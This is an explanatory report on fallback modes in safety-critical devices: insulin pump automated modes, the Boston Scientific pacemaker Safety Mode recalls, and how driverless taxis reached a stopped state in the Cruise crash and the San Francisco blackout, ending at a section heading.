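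Designers can also base the fallback rate on recent doses, as Medtronic did in its older 670G pump. The Omnipod 5 limits the rate to what its manual program would deliver. According to *About Automated Mode*, part of an older Omnipod 5 user guide, this limit applies once the system has gone 20 minutes without sensor readings and entered a "Limited" state. After an hour without readings, the system sounds an alarm and delivers insulin at a steady rate until the connection returns. The limit protects against an unusually high automatic rate, but not against a manual program that is set too high.

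A system can also keep some functions in its fallback state. In the Omnipod 5's manual mode, users can still see the sensor readings and use them to calculate a bolus. This helps if only the algorithm has failed, but if the sensor is wrong, its false reading reaches the bolus calculator, and the user may trust the result.

Patients can take over insulin delivery only if they are awake and well and have a finger-prick glucose meter and spare insulin. The British guidelines advise pump users to keep insulin pens for emergencies. For critically unwell or incapacitated people in hospital, *Diabetes and technology* recommends removing the pump and starting intravenous insulin immediately. Other unwell patients with ketosis should switch from automatic to manual mode and follow the rules for sick days, because illness has changed their needs even though the algorithm has no fault.

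### A simpler rule for a two-hormone system

Reenberg and colleagues' controller delivers both insulin and glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. Insulin cannot be withdrawn once delivered, but glucagon can partly counteract it. The advanced module uses no machine learning. Every five minutes, it searches for the doses over the next six hours that keep predicted glucose closest to a target of 6 mmol/L. When it calculates insulin doses, it penalizes low glucose far more heavily than high glucose, with a weight of one million for predictions below 4.5 mmol/L and 50 for predictions above 10 mmol/L.

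If the search fails to produce a solution, a much simpler rule takes over. With G as the glucose reading in mmol/L, the rule is:

- basal insulin = 0 if G ≤ 8.0, and the nominal rate if G > 8.0;
- bolus insulin = 0;
- glucagon = the smaller of 15 µg and the remaining allowance if G < 4.5, and 0 otherwise.

The remaining allowance is 300 µg minus the glucagon delivered in the previous 23 five-minute steps, which limits the total over two hours to 300 µg. The rule gives the following doses at three example readings.

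| Reading | Basal insulin | Bolus insulin | Glucagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 mmol/L | None | None | Up to 15 µg |
| 7.0 mmol/L | None | None | None |
| 11.0 mmol/L | Nominal rate | None | None |

At a reading of 4.2, the patient gets no new insulin and some glucagon. If the reading stayed there and the patient had received no glucagon earlier, the system would deliver 15 µg every five minutes for 100 minutes, then reach its glucagon limit and deliver none for about 20 minutes.

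A glucose level of 7.0 is well within the usual target range of 3.9 to 10, but the rule still stops basal insulin. If glucose then rose at the average rate that Klonoff and colleagues found, it would pass 8.0 after about half an hour and basal insulin would resume. Glucose would probably keep rising for a while, because the new insulin takes time to work.

At a glucose of 11.0, the full controller could double the basal rate and, if no recent dose counted against the limit, add a correction bolus of up to half a unit. The fallback does neither, so glucose may stay high for hours. A person who eats then also gets no meal bolus from the system. The rule allows moderately high glucose to make a severe low less likely, which is reasonable for a few hours.

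In simulations of the full controller with 50 virtual patients, glucose was in the target range 89.3% of the time, with no lows. Reenberg and colleagues report no results for the fallback alone.

The rule is called an open-loop strategy, but it reads the sensor at every step, so it is a very simple closed loop. It can replace a failed optimizer but cannot protect against a failed sensor. If no reading arrives, the rule does not specify a dose. If the software recorded the missing value as zero, the system would stop insulin and give glucagon, whatever the patient's true glucose.

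A wrong reading can be more dangerous than a missing one:

- If the sensor shows 11.0 when true glucose is 4.2, the patient gets basal insulin and no glucagon. This is dangerous, though less so than the full controller, which might add a bolus.
- If the sensor shows 4.2 when true glucose is 11.0, the patient gets no insulin, and the glucagon pushes glucose higher still.
- If the reading sticks at 7.0, the patient gets no insulin at all until someone notices. On the clinical averages, glucose would approach 17 mmol/L in about six hours, with moderate ketones after eight.

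A dual-hormone system therefore needs at least two fallbacks. If the calculation fails but the sensor is working properly, the system can use the simple rule. If the sensor may be wrong, the pump needs a preset basal rate that doesn't depend on the reading, and someone must check glucose with a meter.

### How often people left automatic mode on the MiniMed 670G

The MiniMed 670G was the first commercial hybrid closed-loop system. The FDA approved it in September 2016, and its early users show what happens when a device falls back often. Its first fallback, which Medtronic's *Safe Basal* describes, was a constant rate based on the user's recent insulin doses. Several conditions started it:

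- the algorithm had been at its minimum rate for two and a half hours, or at its maximum for four;
- the sensor might be reading too low;
- a finger-prick result differed from the sensor reading by 35% or more;
- no sensor data had arrived for more than five minutes.

If the user had not resolved the problem after 90 minutes, the pump switched to manual mode. Some of these triggers could occur without a fault. Four hours at the maximum rate could result from a blocked tube, but also from a large meal such as pizza. The 35% threshold was also fairly loose. With a sensor reading of 7.0 mmol/L, a finger-prick result anywhere between about 4.6 and 9.4 would not have triggered the fallback.

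Children aged 7 to 13 left automatic mode an average of 5.8 times a week, according to *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children*. Prolonged high glucose was one of the main reasons. The children still spent a median of 80.6% of the time in automatic mode. The trial covered 13,738 patient-days without an episode of severe low blood sugar, and the only case of ketoacidosis occurred before the child began using the system. Frequent fallbacks therefore did not cause emergencies in this supervised trial.

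The harm from leaving automatic mode was more gradual. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* (Nallicheri, Mahoney and colleagues, 2022) summarizes trials of the 670G in which the share of time in the target range rose from 56.2% to 65.0% for children and from 68.8% to 73.8% for adults. A user who left automatic mode permanently and returned to the earlier level would therefore lose about one to two hours a day in range. These trials had no control group, so the system may not have caused all of the improvement.

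*New closed-loop insulin systems* (Boughton and Hovorka, 2021) cites a study in which a third of users stopped using automatic mode within a year. Their reasons included sensor calibrations, the number of alarms and the effort of avoiding exits from the mode. *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* followed 71 children on early hybrid closed-loop therapy and found that time in automatic mode fell from 78% at four weeks to 63% at six months. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* reports that 31% of one diverse group of adults never turned automatic mode on.

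People who spent more time in automatic mode had better glucose control, but each could cause the other. People with poor control had more long spells of high glucose, which triggered exits from automatic mode. They then got more alarms and less benefit from the automation, and may have been more likely to give up on it.

High dropout can be avoided. In *One-year experience of hybrid closed-loop system in children and adolescents*, participants followed a structured program that began with seven days of wearing the sensor alone. After a year, none had dropped out, and they were still in automatic mode 85.6% of the time. The study could not show which part of the program produced these results, and it selected its participants, so other clinics might not get the same results.

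### Current systems

The 670G findings are now mainly historical. The best evidence for what changed is a randomized trial in which 113 people aged 14 to 29 used both the 670G's algorithm and Medtronic's next one, the basis of the 780G, with the same type of pump and sensor. Time in automatic mode was 75% with the old algorithm and 86% with the new one, and time in range rose from 63% to 67%. Since the hardware was the same, better software must have prevented many of the exits from automatic mode.

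*Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* reports that participants in the 780G's main trial left automatic mode only 1.2 times a week and spent more than 94% of the time in closed loop. Common reasons for exits were missed calibrations, expired sensors and users turning the mode off themselves. When there is a problem, the 780G can deliver insulin based on past doses for four hours before it exits, according to MiniMed's *Returning to SmartGuard feature*, compared with 90 minutes on the 670G. The longer limit reduces exits, but users may spend more time on a rate that isn't adjusted to their glucose.

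Figures from ordinary use are similar. In their 2024 review, Boughton and Hovorka report that more than 100,000 users of the 780G spent 90% of the time in closed loop, and nearly 70,000 users of the Omnipod 5 spent 94%. *Hybrid closed-loop therapy in adults with type 1 diabetes in England* (2025) reports that 15 of 435 adults (3.4%) had stopped after about 10 months, far fewer than the earlier one-third. However, the two groups may have differed in age, training and motivation, and the English data do not adequately explain why people stopped.

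Sensors still cause problems. In the English study, 19 of 36 adverse events involved sensor failures, inaccuracies or skin reactions. Manufacturers are also still working to reduce exits from automated mode. In 2026 the industry publisher Close Concerns asked how far an updated Omnipod 5 algorithm would reduce them in ordinary use.

Exits from closed loop can be long even when they are less frequent. In the 780G trial, participants spent up to 10 hours a week outside closed loop. If exits account for all of that time, they lasted up to about eight hours on average. About a quarter of exits happened at night, so the fallback has to be safe for a person who sleeps through the alarm.

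### A specification for one fallback

The specification below covers the loss of reliable glucose readings in a hypothetical insulin-only system that adults use at home. Some limits come from the devices above and others are illustrative, so a manufacturer would have to test all of them. The maximum duration is the hardest entry to set. After four hours without a meter check, nobody can be confident that the fixed rate is still safe, but stopping insulin would probably be worse, so the pump has to continue while the alarm alerts someone else. Patients in the excluded groups need a different fallback in place before they start using the system, such as a caregiver who receives the alarms.

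| Item | Specification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | No valid reading for 20 minutes, or a meter result that differs from the sensor by 35% or more | Short gaps are common, and a false reading is as dangerous as a missing one |
| Action | Deliver a constant basal rate, either the recent average or the manual program's rate, whichever is lower. If the algorithm had already suspended insulin for a low, keep it off until a meter check shows that glucose has recovered, for at most two hours in total | A two-hour stop raises glucose by about 4 mmol/L on average, which is tolerable for someone who started low |
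| Maximum duration | Four hours without a meter check. After that, keep the basal rate running, sound a continuous alarm and alert a chosen contact | Needs change over time, but a complete stop leads toward ketoacidosis |
| Dose limits | No automatic boluses. Allow a meal bolus only after a meter check, and subtract insulin that is still active. Never exceed the manual basal program | Nobody can withdraw an excessive dose |
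| Message to the user | "Automatic control is OFF. Background insulin is still running. Check your glucose with a meter now." Repeat every 15 minutes until the user responds | The user needs to know what has stopped, what continues and what to do |
| Excluded patients | People who are ill with ketones; people who cannot use a meter or respond to an alarm; people who do not notice low glucose and have nobody to alert; anyone whose manual program is out of date | For these people, the fixed rate may be wrong or nobody may correct it |
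| Exit condition | Three valid sensor readings in a row and a meter result within 20% of the latest one. The algorithm must count all insulin given during the fallback | A restored signal may still be wrong, and uncounted insulin could lead to a second dose |

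## Checking the fallback against the patients who depend on it most

A fallback can suit most patients and still endanger the few who most need the function it replaces. Safety Mode, the fallback in Boston Scientific's Accolade family of pacemakers, had this problem. These devices run conventional firmware (software stored in the device), not AI, and the original fault was in the battery. The FDA lists the cause as a nonconforming material or component. The case is still relevant because the fallback itself interrupted treatment. The normal pacing program corresponds to the advanced module, and Safety Mode is the simpler program that replaces it.

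### From a weak battery to Safety Mode

A pacemaker senses the heart's electrical signals through wires called leads and delivers a small pulse if no beat arrives in time. Clinicians adjust its settings for each patient over a radio link, known as telemetry. The same link lets a clinic monitor the device through a communicator in the patient's home.

Boston Scientific (2024) described the fault in a letter to doctors in December 2024. In some devices built before September 2018, variations in battery assembly had produced an unexpected concentration of lithium salts. This could leave too little electrolyte between the battery's electrodes and raise its impedance (its internal resistance), usually once the battery had about four years or less remaining. A device then reached Safety Mode in four steps:

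1. A telemetry session drew a large current, and the battery's voltage dipped.
2. If the voltage fell below a minimum, the device reset itself, which interrupted the session.
3. Later sessions caused further dips and resets.
4. After three resets within 48 hours, the device entered Safety Mode.

The voltage a battery supplies is roughly

V = V₀ − I × R

where V₀ is its voltage with no load, I is the current and R is the internal resistance. Suppose V₀ is 3 volts, the device needs at least 2.2 volts, and telemetry draws 1 milliamp. These figures are invented. With a resistance of 100 ohms, the voltage during telemetry is 2.9 volts. With 1,000 ohms it is 2.0 volts, and the device resets. If pacing draws only 0.02 milliamps, the same worn battery still supplies 2.98 volts for pacing. A device could therefore lose its normal pacing program because of the radio's demands, even though the battery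 could still support pacing.

About 70% of Safety Mode events happened while clinicians were checking the device in their offices, so the routine check was the usual trigger. The other 30% happened elsewhere, where nobody was monitoring the patient's heart.

Nobody can reprogram a device in Safety Mode or return it to normal operation. A surgeon has to replace it.

### How muscle signals can stop the pacing

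Safety Mode paces the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers, at 72.5 pulses a minute, or one every 0.83 seconds. If the device senses a beat, it withholds the next pulse and restarts the timer. This is correct for a real heartbeat, but the device does the same for any signal it mistakes for one. False signals arriving twice a second could block every pulse for as long as they lasted.

Two settings make such mistakes more likely. The first is unipolar sensing, in which the device measures the voltage between the tip of the lead in the heart and the device's metal case in the chest. *A Fortuitous Syncope. The pitfalls of Integrated Bipolar Defibrillator Leads* (Salukhe, Wright and colleagues, 2008) puts the distance between these two points at about 100 to 150 mm. Bipolar sensing uses two electrodes near the tip of the lead, up to about 8 mm apart. Because its electrodes are farther apart,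 unipolar sensing picks up electrical activity from more of the surrounding muscle, including the chest muscles that move the arm.

The second is high sensitivity. Safety Mode has an automatic sensitivity setting of 0.25 millivolts, whereas *Daily Measurements from Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices to Assess Health Status* gives 2 to 3 millivolts as a usual minimum for the ventricle. The comparison is rough because an automatic setting adapts to the signal, but the device can still respond to much weaker signals than usual.

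These settings have advantages for some patients. Unipolar operation can continue if the second electrode's wire breaks. High sensitivity helps the device detect weak natural beats and avoid a mistimed pulse, which in rare cases can set off a dangerous rhythm. If the device classifies a signal as noise while in Safety Mode, it paces at a fixed rate and ignores what it senses, but the reports of interrupted pacing suggest that this defense misses some muscle signals. Clinicians can often force a pacemaker to pace at a fixed rate by holding a magnet over it, but Safety Mode disables the magnet response.

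### One fallback, two patients

Suppose two people with pacemakers in Safety Mode each lift a heavy bag, and their chest muscles produce false signals that stop the pacing for five seconds. The first person's heart beats 45 times a minute without help, so it beats three or four times in those five seconds, and the person may notice nothing. The second person has no adequate heartbeat without the pacemaker. The pacemaker should deliver about six pulses but delivers none, so the heart stops beating. This person may faint and fall, and a longer interruption could be fatal.

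Doctors call the second person pacemaker-dependent. Safety Mode can also harm people who need the pacemaker to coordinate the upper and lower chambers, because it paces only the lower ones. Some people with heart failure have a cardiac resynchronization pacemaker (CRT-P), which coordinates the two lower chambers. Safety Mode still paces both lower chambers in these devices, but its standard settings may not suit the patient.

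Doctors can often tell whether a patient depends on a pacemaker, but it is harder to tell whether the patient's muscles will interrupt the pacing. Boston Scientific warned in its *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (August 2025) that exercises such as tensing the muscles do not reliably predict these interruptions. A dependent patient who passes such a test in the clinic could still collapse at home.

The danger was known before the Accolade notice. The Heart Rhythm Society's *Update to 2021 Advisory Regarding Certain Boston Scientific Pacemakers* (2023) concerns the company's older Ingenio family, which had a similar battery problem and the same main Safety Mode settings. Boston Scientific first warned doctors about the battery problem in June 2021. By December 2023, the company had reports of three deaths in pacemaker-dependent patients and 15 reports of pauses during device checks, some lasting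 about 20 seconds, or about 24 missed pulses at 72.5 pulses a minute.

The Ingenio figures also show how an average can hide this danger. About 49% of affected devices would enter Safety Mode by 11 years, but Boston Scientific estimated the chance of life-threatening harm by then at 1 in 769 if doctors did not replace the device as advised. That implies about one life-threatening event for every 377 entries into Safety Mode. Yet Boston Scientific also reports that, among patients at particular risk, Caughron and colleagues found major complications in 52% of those whose pacemakers entered the mode. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the study counted a broader range of harms, from near-fainting to death. Still, a designer who saw only the 1-in-377 figure could easily conclude that the fallback was safe.

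*Safety of a pacemaker mode intended to protect patients* (Bahbah, Hauser and colleagues, 2025) compares Safety Mode with other manufacturers' backup modes, using ten years of reports to the FDA. It found 648 major adverse events in backup modes, of which 537 involved Safety Mode, 80 Abbott's backup mode and 31 Medtronic's. These are counts, not rates, and the battery fault may have put more Boston Scientific devices into backup. But reports mentioned withheld pacing or false sensing in 204 of the 354 fainting events in Safety Mode, and in none of the 71 in the other two modes. This suggests that the difference comes from Safety Mode's settings as well as from the number of devices that entered it.

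### The reported injuries and deaths

The official totals grew as the company and the FDA widened the action to more devices.

| Date | Devices covered | Reported injuries | Reported deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 203,000 | No figure given | 2 |
| February 2025 | About 203,000 | 832 | 2 |
| March 18, 2026 | More than 1.4 million | 2,557 serious injuries | 4 |

MedTech Dive reported the number of devices in the first action. The February totals come from the FDA's *Pacemaker Recall* and the March totals from the FDA's *Pacemaker Correction*. Cardiovascular Business' *Boston Scientific pacemakers recalled again* gives the number of devices in the 2026 recall. The first two patients who died were pacemaker-dependent, and their devices had entered Safety Mode outside a clinic. The FDA has not described the circumstances of the other two deaths.

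The injury totals probably include many operations to replace a pacemaker early. Under the US federal reporting rules in the eCFR, an injury can count as serious if it requires intervention to prevent permanent impairment. The underlying statute, in OpenJurist's *21 USC 360i*, specifies "medical or surgical intervention". Boston Scientific has also described early replacement as the most common clinical outcome. The FDA does not break down its total, so the share due to replacement surgery is unknown.

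The number of Safety Mode events supports this reading. In August 2025, Boston Scientific reported 1,360 events caused by high battery impedance among about 1.84 million devices distributed worldwide. Seven months later there were 2,557 reports of serious injury. Safety Mode events are unlikely to have almost doubled while clinics were installing software to prevent them. Some reports may be duplicates, and others may concern patients who had surgery after a battery warning, before their devices entered Safety Mode. These patients did not collapse, but they had an operation they would otherwise have needed later, if at all.

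### Giving up the radio link to protect pacing

Boston Scientific's first software repair, released in August 2025, changed which function the pacemaker loses. The device now gives up wireless telemetry to keep pacing with the patient's own settings, a form of graceful degradation. Each day it tests its battery with very short bursts of telemetry. It sends an alert if the impedance is elevated, and if the impedance continues to rise, it disables wireless telemetry before repeated resets can trigger Safety Mode. Clinicians can still communicate with the device by holding a wand close to it.

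The radio link also carries warnings. Once the device disables wireless telemetry, the clinic no longer receives these or any other data from the patient's home, and after 14 days or more the monitoring website may list the patient as not monitored. An unplugged communicator can have the same effect, so staff have to rule that out before calling the patient in. Boston Scientific designed the earlier alert to give at least three months' warning, but a device whose battery is already in poor condition when a clinic installs the software may lose telemetry without that alert.

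In August the company told doctors that the update eliminated the possibility of Safety Mode outside the clinic due to high battery impedance. It withdrew that assurance a month later. In the September version of Boston Scientific's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2025), it acknowledged two unintended behaviors:

- The software disabled full telemetry sessions but not the brief automatic wake-ups that the device uses to start remote monitoring. These used less power, but they could still trigger Safety Mode as the battery aged.
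- A nearby magnet could distort the daily battery test, so that the device disabled wireless telemetry when the battery was healthy.

The first error left some patients exposed to the failure that the update was supposed to prevent. The second was much less dangerous, because pacing continued and the loss was reversible. Boston Scientific still recommended the update, judging that its benefits outweighed the risks of preventive replacement.

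A second update, in March 2026, corrected both behaviors. It also fixed a possible fault, not yet reported in any patient, that could have left the battery status stuck. A companion version of Boston Scientific's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2026) explains how clinics can re-enable telemetry in devices affected by a magnet.

The repair is also expected to shorten the life of some devices. In August 2025 Boston Scientific expected batteries to last their normal time as long as the software kept the device out of Safety Mode. By March 2026, in the main *Urgent Medical Device Correction*, it estimated that 7.6% of CRT-Ps and dual-chamber pacemakers with extended-life batteries would disable telemetry due to high impedance and therefore need early replacement. These devices would lose 10.9% of their projected life on average, or about 13 months for a device expected to last ten years.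 The company puts the average loss across all such devices at 1%, but that figure combines the more than nine in ten patients who lose nothing with the minority who need surgery early. The estimate is also uncertain because it comes from devices that had run the first update for no more than three months.

The company's letters describe no change to Safety Mode's pacing settings. The updates make one route into Safety Mode much rarer, but a device that enters it for another reason would presumably still use unipolar sensing at high sensitivity. Bahbah and colleagues found that high battery impedance was the most common cause of Safety Mode but not the only one.

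### Early replacement and the risk that remains

In December 2024, Boston Scientific advised doctors to replace affected devices early in patients at risk of harm, once the battery had four years or less remaining. It dropped this advice when the first update became available. Both the company and the FDA now recommend against replacing devices preventively before a test has confirmed high impedance.

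Replacement surgery has risks of its own, including infection and damage to the leads, according to Arrhythmia Alliance, a British charity for people with heart rhythm disorders. Most of the operations would also be unnecessary. Among the CRT-Ps in the original notice, 3.27% entered Safety Mode within 117 months, so surgeons would have to replace about 31 of them to prevent one entry. Even if every patient were at particular risk and 52% of entries led to a major complication, preventing one such complication would take about 59 operations. Among standard-battery dual-chamber pacemakers not covered by the original notice, 0.14% entered Safety Mode within 102 months, so preventing one entry would take about 700 operations.

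Those rates predate the software updates, and the updates should further weaken the case for preventive surgery. Under the earlier decision rule, if a repair reduces the harm from a fault, the fault must be more probable before intervening is justified.

False alarms can also lead to unnecessary surgery. The FDA warns that the battery alert may be oversensitive, so it directs doctors to consult the company's technical staff about each device rather than operate after every alert.

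Some danger remains in the clinic, because communicating through a wand can still trigger Safety Mode. According to Boston Scientific, this risk applies to patients who meet all three of these conditions:

- they are pacemaker-dependent;
- the company's remote system does not monitor them;
- they have a CRT-P or an extended-life dual-chamber pacemaker with three years or less of battery life remaining.

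For at-risk patients whose doctors had not yet replaced their devices, the December 2024 letter suggested that clinics consider having the patient lie down during checks, with resuscitation equipment and qualified staff nearby. The same precautions seem sensible for this smaller group. They do not prevent a pause in pacing, but they make a fall less likely and allow staff to help sooner.

### Two checks for a fallback

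Designers should test a fallback on the patients who depend most on the function it replaces. If one patient in 20 had no adequate heartbeat without pacing, an ordinary sample of 50 would include only two or three of them, and the average result could look excellent even if the fallback failed them all. Nobody should stop a dependent patient's pacing as an experiment, but engineers can connect the device to a simulated heart that produces no beats and feed it recorded muscle signals. The fallback passes only if pacing continues. A simulated heart with a healthy rhythm would miss the problem, because it would keep beating when pacing paused.

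The test also has to include the fault that triggers the fallback, because a bench test of Safety Mode with a fresh battery would not reveal how soon a battery in poor condition might run out. Safety Mode delivers strong 5-volt pulses, which drain the battery further. Pacemakers normally reserve enough battery capacity for three months while doctors arrange a replacement, but Boston Scientific warned that a device in Safety Mode might not last that long.

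One set of factory settings may not pass this check for every patient. Lower sensitivity would help prevent muscle signals from inhibiting pacing in a dependent patient, but it could make the device pace over another patient's natural beats. Alternatively, a clinician could choose a fallback for each patient in advance and review it when the patient's condition changes. The device would need to protect these stored settings from the resets that trigger the fallback, and it would still need a universal setting in case they became corrupted.

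The other check is whether anyone can reverse the fallback and, if so, how quickly and at what risk. The two fallbacks in the updated Accolade devices differ sharply on these points.

| Question | Safety Mode | Wireless telemetry off |
|---|---|---|
| What can a dependent patient lose? | The heartbeat, while false signals last | Remote monitoring |
| Who can reverse it? | Nobody; a surgeon must replace the device | A clinic, if a magnet caused a false alarm |
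| What if the battery really is failing? | Replacement soon, or as an emergency for patients at risk | Planned early replacement |

Leaving Safety Mode is dangerous, and a designer who considered only how the device enters it would miss this risk. In unipolar pacing, the current returns through the device's metal case, so pacing stops when the surgeon lifts the device out of the chest. Electrical cutting tools can also produce signals that the device wrongly detects as heartbeats. Arrhythmia Alliance notes that a dependent patient may need a temporary pacing wire during the operation.

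A reversible fallback can still fail repeatedly if the original fault remains. *High‐impedance alerts with pulse generator—Lead mismatch* describes pacemakers that switched automatically to unipolar operation when a lead's electrical resistance appeared abnormal. Here too, false signals could stop the pacing. Clinicians reprogrammed devices to bipolar operation, but in five patients the same lead triggered the switch again. Two patients with significant pauses had early surgery, partly because clinicians could not reliably keep their devices in bipolar mode.

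## Why stopping or handing over can be dangerous: cars and aircraft

Safety Mode paces every patient's heart in the same preset way. An automated car cannot rely on one fixed response, because stopping is safe in a parking lot but dangerous on a railroad crossing. It has to choose where to stop, sometimes just after it has misjudged the road. Two incidents with driverless taxis and one airliner crash show how that choice, or a handover to a person, can go wrong. The taxis relied partly on machine learning, while the airliner used conventional software.

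### The minimal risk condition

A driverless car's fallback state is usually called a minimal risk condition. The term comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, which describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue.

At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over and is expected to reach the minimal risk condition. At Level 4, the system must be able to reach it alone. J3016 does not specify how, so the car may stop in its current path, leave the traffic lane first or drive back to its depot, depending on the failure and the conditions. Koopman points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the remaining risk need not be the lowest possible. J3016 also imposes no requirements on manufacturers.

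Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, wants to give the term a minimum standard. In an essay for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2022), Smith distinguishes two conditions. The attainable condition is the best the car can reach given everything wrong with it, including faults in the driving system. The expected condition is what a working driving system should reach with the same vehicle on the same road. Smith uses three examples to show when the two differ.

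| Event | Attainable condition | Expected condition |
|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane |
| A blizzard blocks a narrow road | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane |
| A collision with a deer destroys critical sensors | Stop in the lane | Stop on the shoulder |

Smith proposes that, at a minimum, a car must stop outside any active traffic lane unless the road or some part of the vehicle other than the driving system prevents it. After hitting the deer, the car may do the best it can and still fall short of this standard, because the vehicle could have reached the shoulder but the driving system couldn't detect a way there.

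Smith's main argument is that the present definition is circular. If the minimal risk condition is whatever state a system can reach, then a system that can only stop in its lane always reaches it and qualifies as Level 4, which would eliminate Level 3. A minimum requirement for that condition would also prevent a manufacturer from lowering the standard for its own car by leaving out a backup power supply. Smith acknowledges that someone must then decide where the driving system ends and the rest of the vehicle begins. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either. This drawback seems tolerable, since J3016 already draws such a line elsewhere.

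The term "minimal risk condition" has begun to change, but its definition still sets no minimum level of safety. J3016's 2021 definition appears to remain current. The British standards body BSI lists the matching international text, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), as current but under review, and its German counterpart, DIN, lists an ISO/SAE committee draft of the next edition. The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted two regulations on automated driving in June 2026, according to the FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026). Documents from that work use "mitigated risk condition" instead. The new term is more accurate because it implies only that the risk is lower, but Smith has called the possible change to SAE's term unfortunate.

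Proposed UN guidance, which the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs summarizes in *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, confirms that the requirements specify when a car must reach this condition but not how it gets there or where it ends up. SAE's *ADS* (2026), an April proposal on the UN reporting rules for automated driving systems, notes that the text therefore does not require a report under this heading when a car reaches the condition in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other road users on the way.

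### The Cruise crash

At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi with no passengers was waiting at a red light in San Francisco beside a human-driven Nissan. Remote staff in Arizona could advise the taxi when it sent a request for help, but they did not watch it continuously. The light turned green, both cars moved off, and a pedestrian began to cross the far side of the intersection against her signal. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed what followed from an investigation that Cruise had commissioned. The times below are measured from the moment the taxi hit her.

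| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk. The taxi is moving at about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the taxi's lane. The taxi has accelerated to about 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph in the next lane |
| −0.78 s | She enters the taxi's lane about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 s | The taxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 s | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph. Its software records a side impact |
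| 1.78 s | The taxi stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 s | It begins to pull over |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode |
| 8.8 s | The taxi comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet |

The taxi accelerated toward the crosswalk because a machine-learning model predicted that the pedestrian would be clear of its lane in time. The taxi was also tracking the Nissan, and the predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision, but the software did not consider collisions between other road users. After the Nissan hit her, the taxi detected her only intermittently. It finally braked because something occupied the road ahead, which its designers had programmed it to treat as a possible pedestrian. If the taxi had braked as soon as she entered the lane, it would not have hit her.

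The software used tracking data from just before the impact to determine the type of collision. That data was poor, partly because the taxi's own body hid the pedestrian from its laser sensors, and the software classified the collision as a side impact. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) explains that Cruise had programmed its taxis to pull over after a side impact. The taxi requested remote guidance but started moving a twentieth of a second after it stopped, without waiting for an answer. It was already pulling over when staff connected, within about five seconds of the impact.

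The maneuver could have continued for up to 100 feet. The pedestrian's body made a front wheel spin, and the taxi responded to the wheel slip by gradually slowing to a stop, with a rear wheel on her legs. She survived with severe injuries. The investigators found no hardware or software failure, so a monitor that checked only for such failures would not have intervened before the pullover.

### A safe maneuver needs the judgment that failed

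Pulling over is sensible after a minor side impact, and Smith's floor would normally require it. The floor makes an exception when the road situation prevents a safe move, as a person under the car plainly does, so the taxi should have stayed still. But it could apply the exception only with the information that she was there, which it had just lost.

The decision can be written as a comparison. Let p be the probability that someone is trapped under the car or touching it, D the harm from moving in that case, and W the harm from blocking the lane while a remote worker looks. Moving at once is better only if

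p × D < W

Suppose dragging a person is 10,000 times as harmful as blocking a lane for a minute. The car should then move only if the chance that someone is trapped is below 1 in 10,000. A system that has just mistaken a run-over for a side impact cannot estimate that chance so precisely. More computing power would not help if the calculation still relied on the same mistake about the collision.

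Under a safer rule, the car would stay where it was after any impact that might involve a person, regardless of p, until somebody had looked. Koopman recommends waiting for remote confirmation, and the investigators thought that an alert human driver would not have driven on without checking. But a waiting car can block the road, and city officials had complained for months about robotaxis blocking roads and emergency responders. Koopman suggests that this pressure may be why Cruise chose an immediate pullover. The investigators gave no reason beyond the wish to reach a minimal risk condition.

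The check that ended the dragging was much cruder than the one that misread the collision. It only had to detect that the wheels were slipping, not recognize a person, so it worked even though the taxi's model of the scene was wrong. But the taxi took three seconds to stop after the degraded mode began, and a harder stop would have shortened the dragging.

### The San Francisco blackout

Asking a person to confirm a maneuver works only if someone is free to answer. On December 20, 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly one-third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo had programmed its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. The company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask remote staff to confirm its choice. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many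 requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

Waymo did not say how many cars waited or for how long, so a success rate cannot be calculated from the 7,000 crossings. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that Waymo's taxis froze and caused traffic jams. As city officials urged residents to stay off the streets, the company paused its service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to depots in waves.

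Shortly after the event, Smith considered several possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The blackout might have cut the wireless link to the remote staff, or the cars might have rejected every suggestion the staff could make. Smith also suggested that the queue might have been poorly managed, which fits Waymo's later explanation. In the photographs, some stopped taxis were blocking others, so staff would have needed to free certain cars first. A system that handles each car separately might miss this.

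Smith argues that a car that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, is arguably Level 3 rather than Level 4. J3016 partly supports this view, because it defines remote assistance as advice that helps a car continue its trip, and the driving system still has to perform any fallback itself. A Level 4 car that gets no answer from a remote assistant should therefore have another safe response.

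Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and it says they worked during smaller outages. Its software change gives cars information about regional power failures so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively", presumably with fewer requests. The safety of this change depends on how often remote staff had been correcting bad decisions, and Waymo did not publish that figure.

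### Why a fallback that works for one car can fail for a fleet

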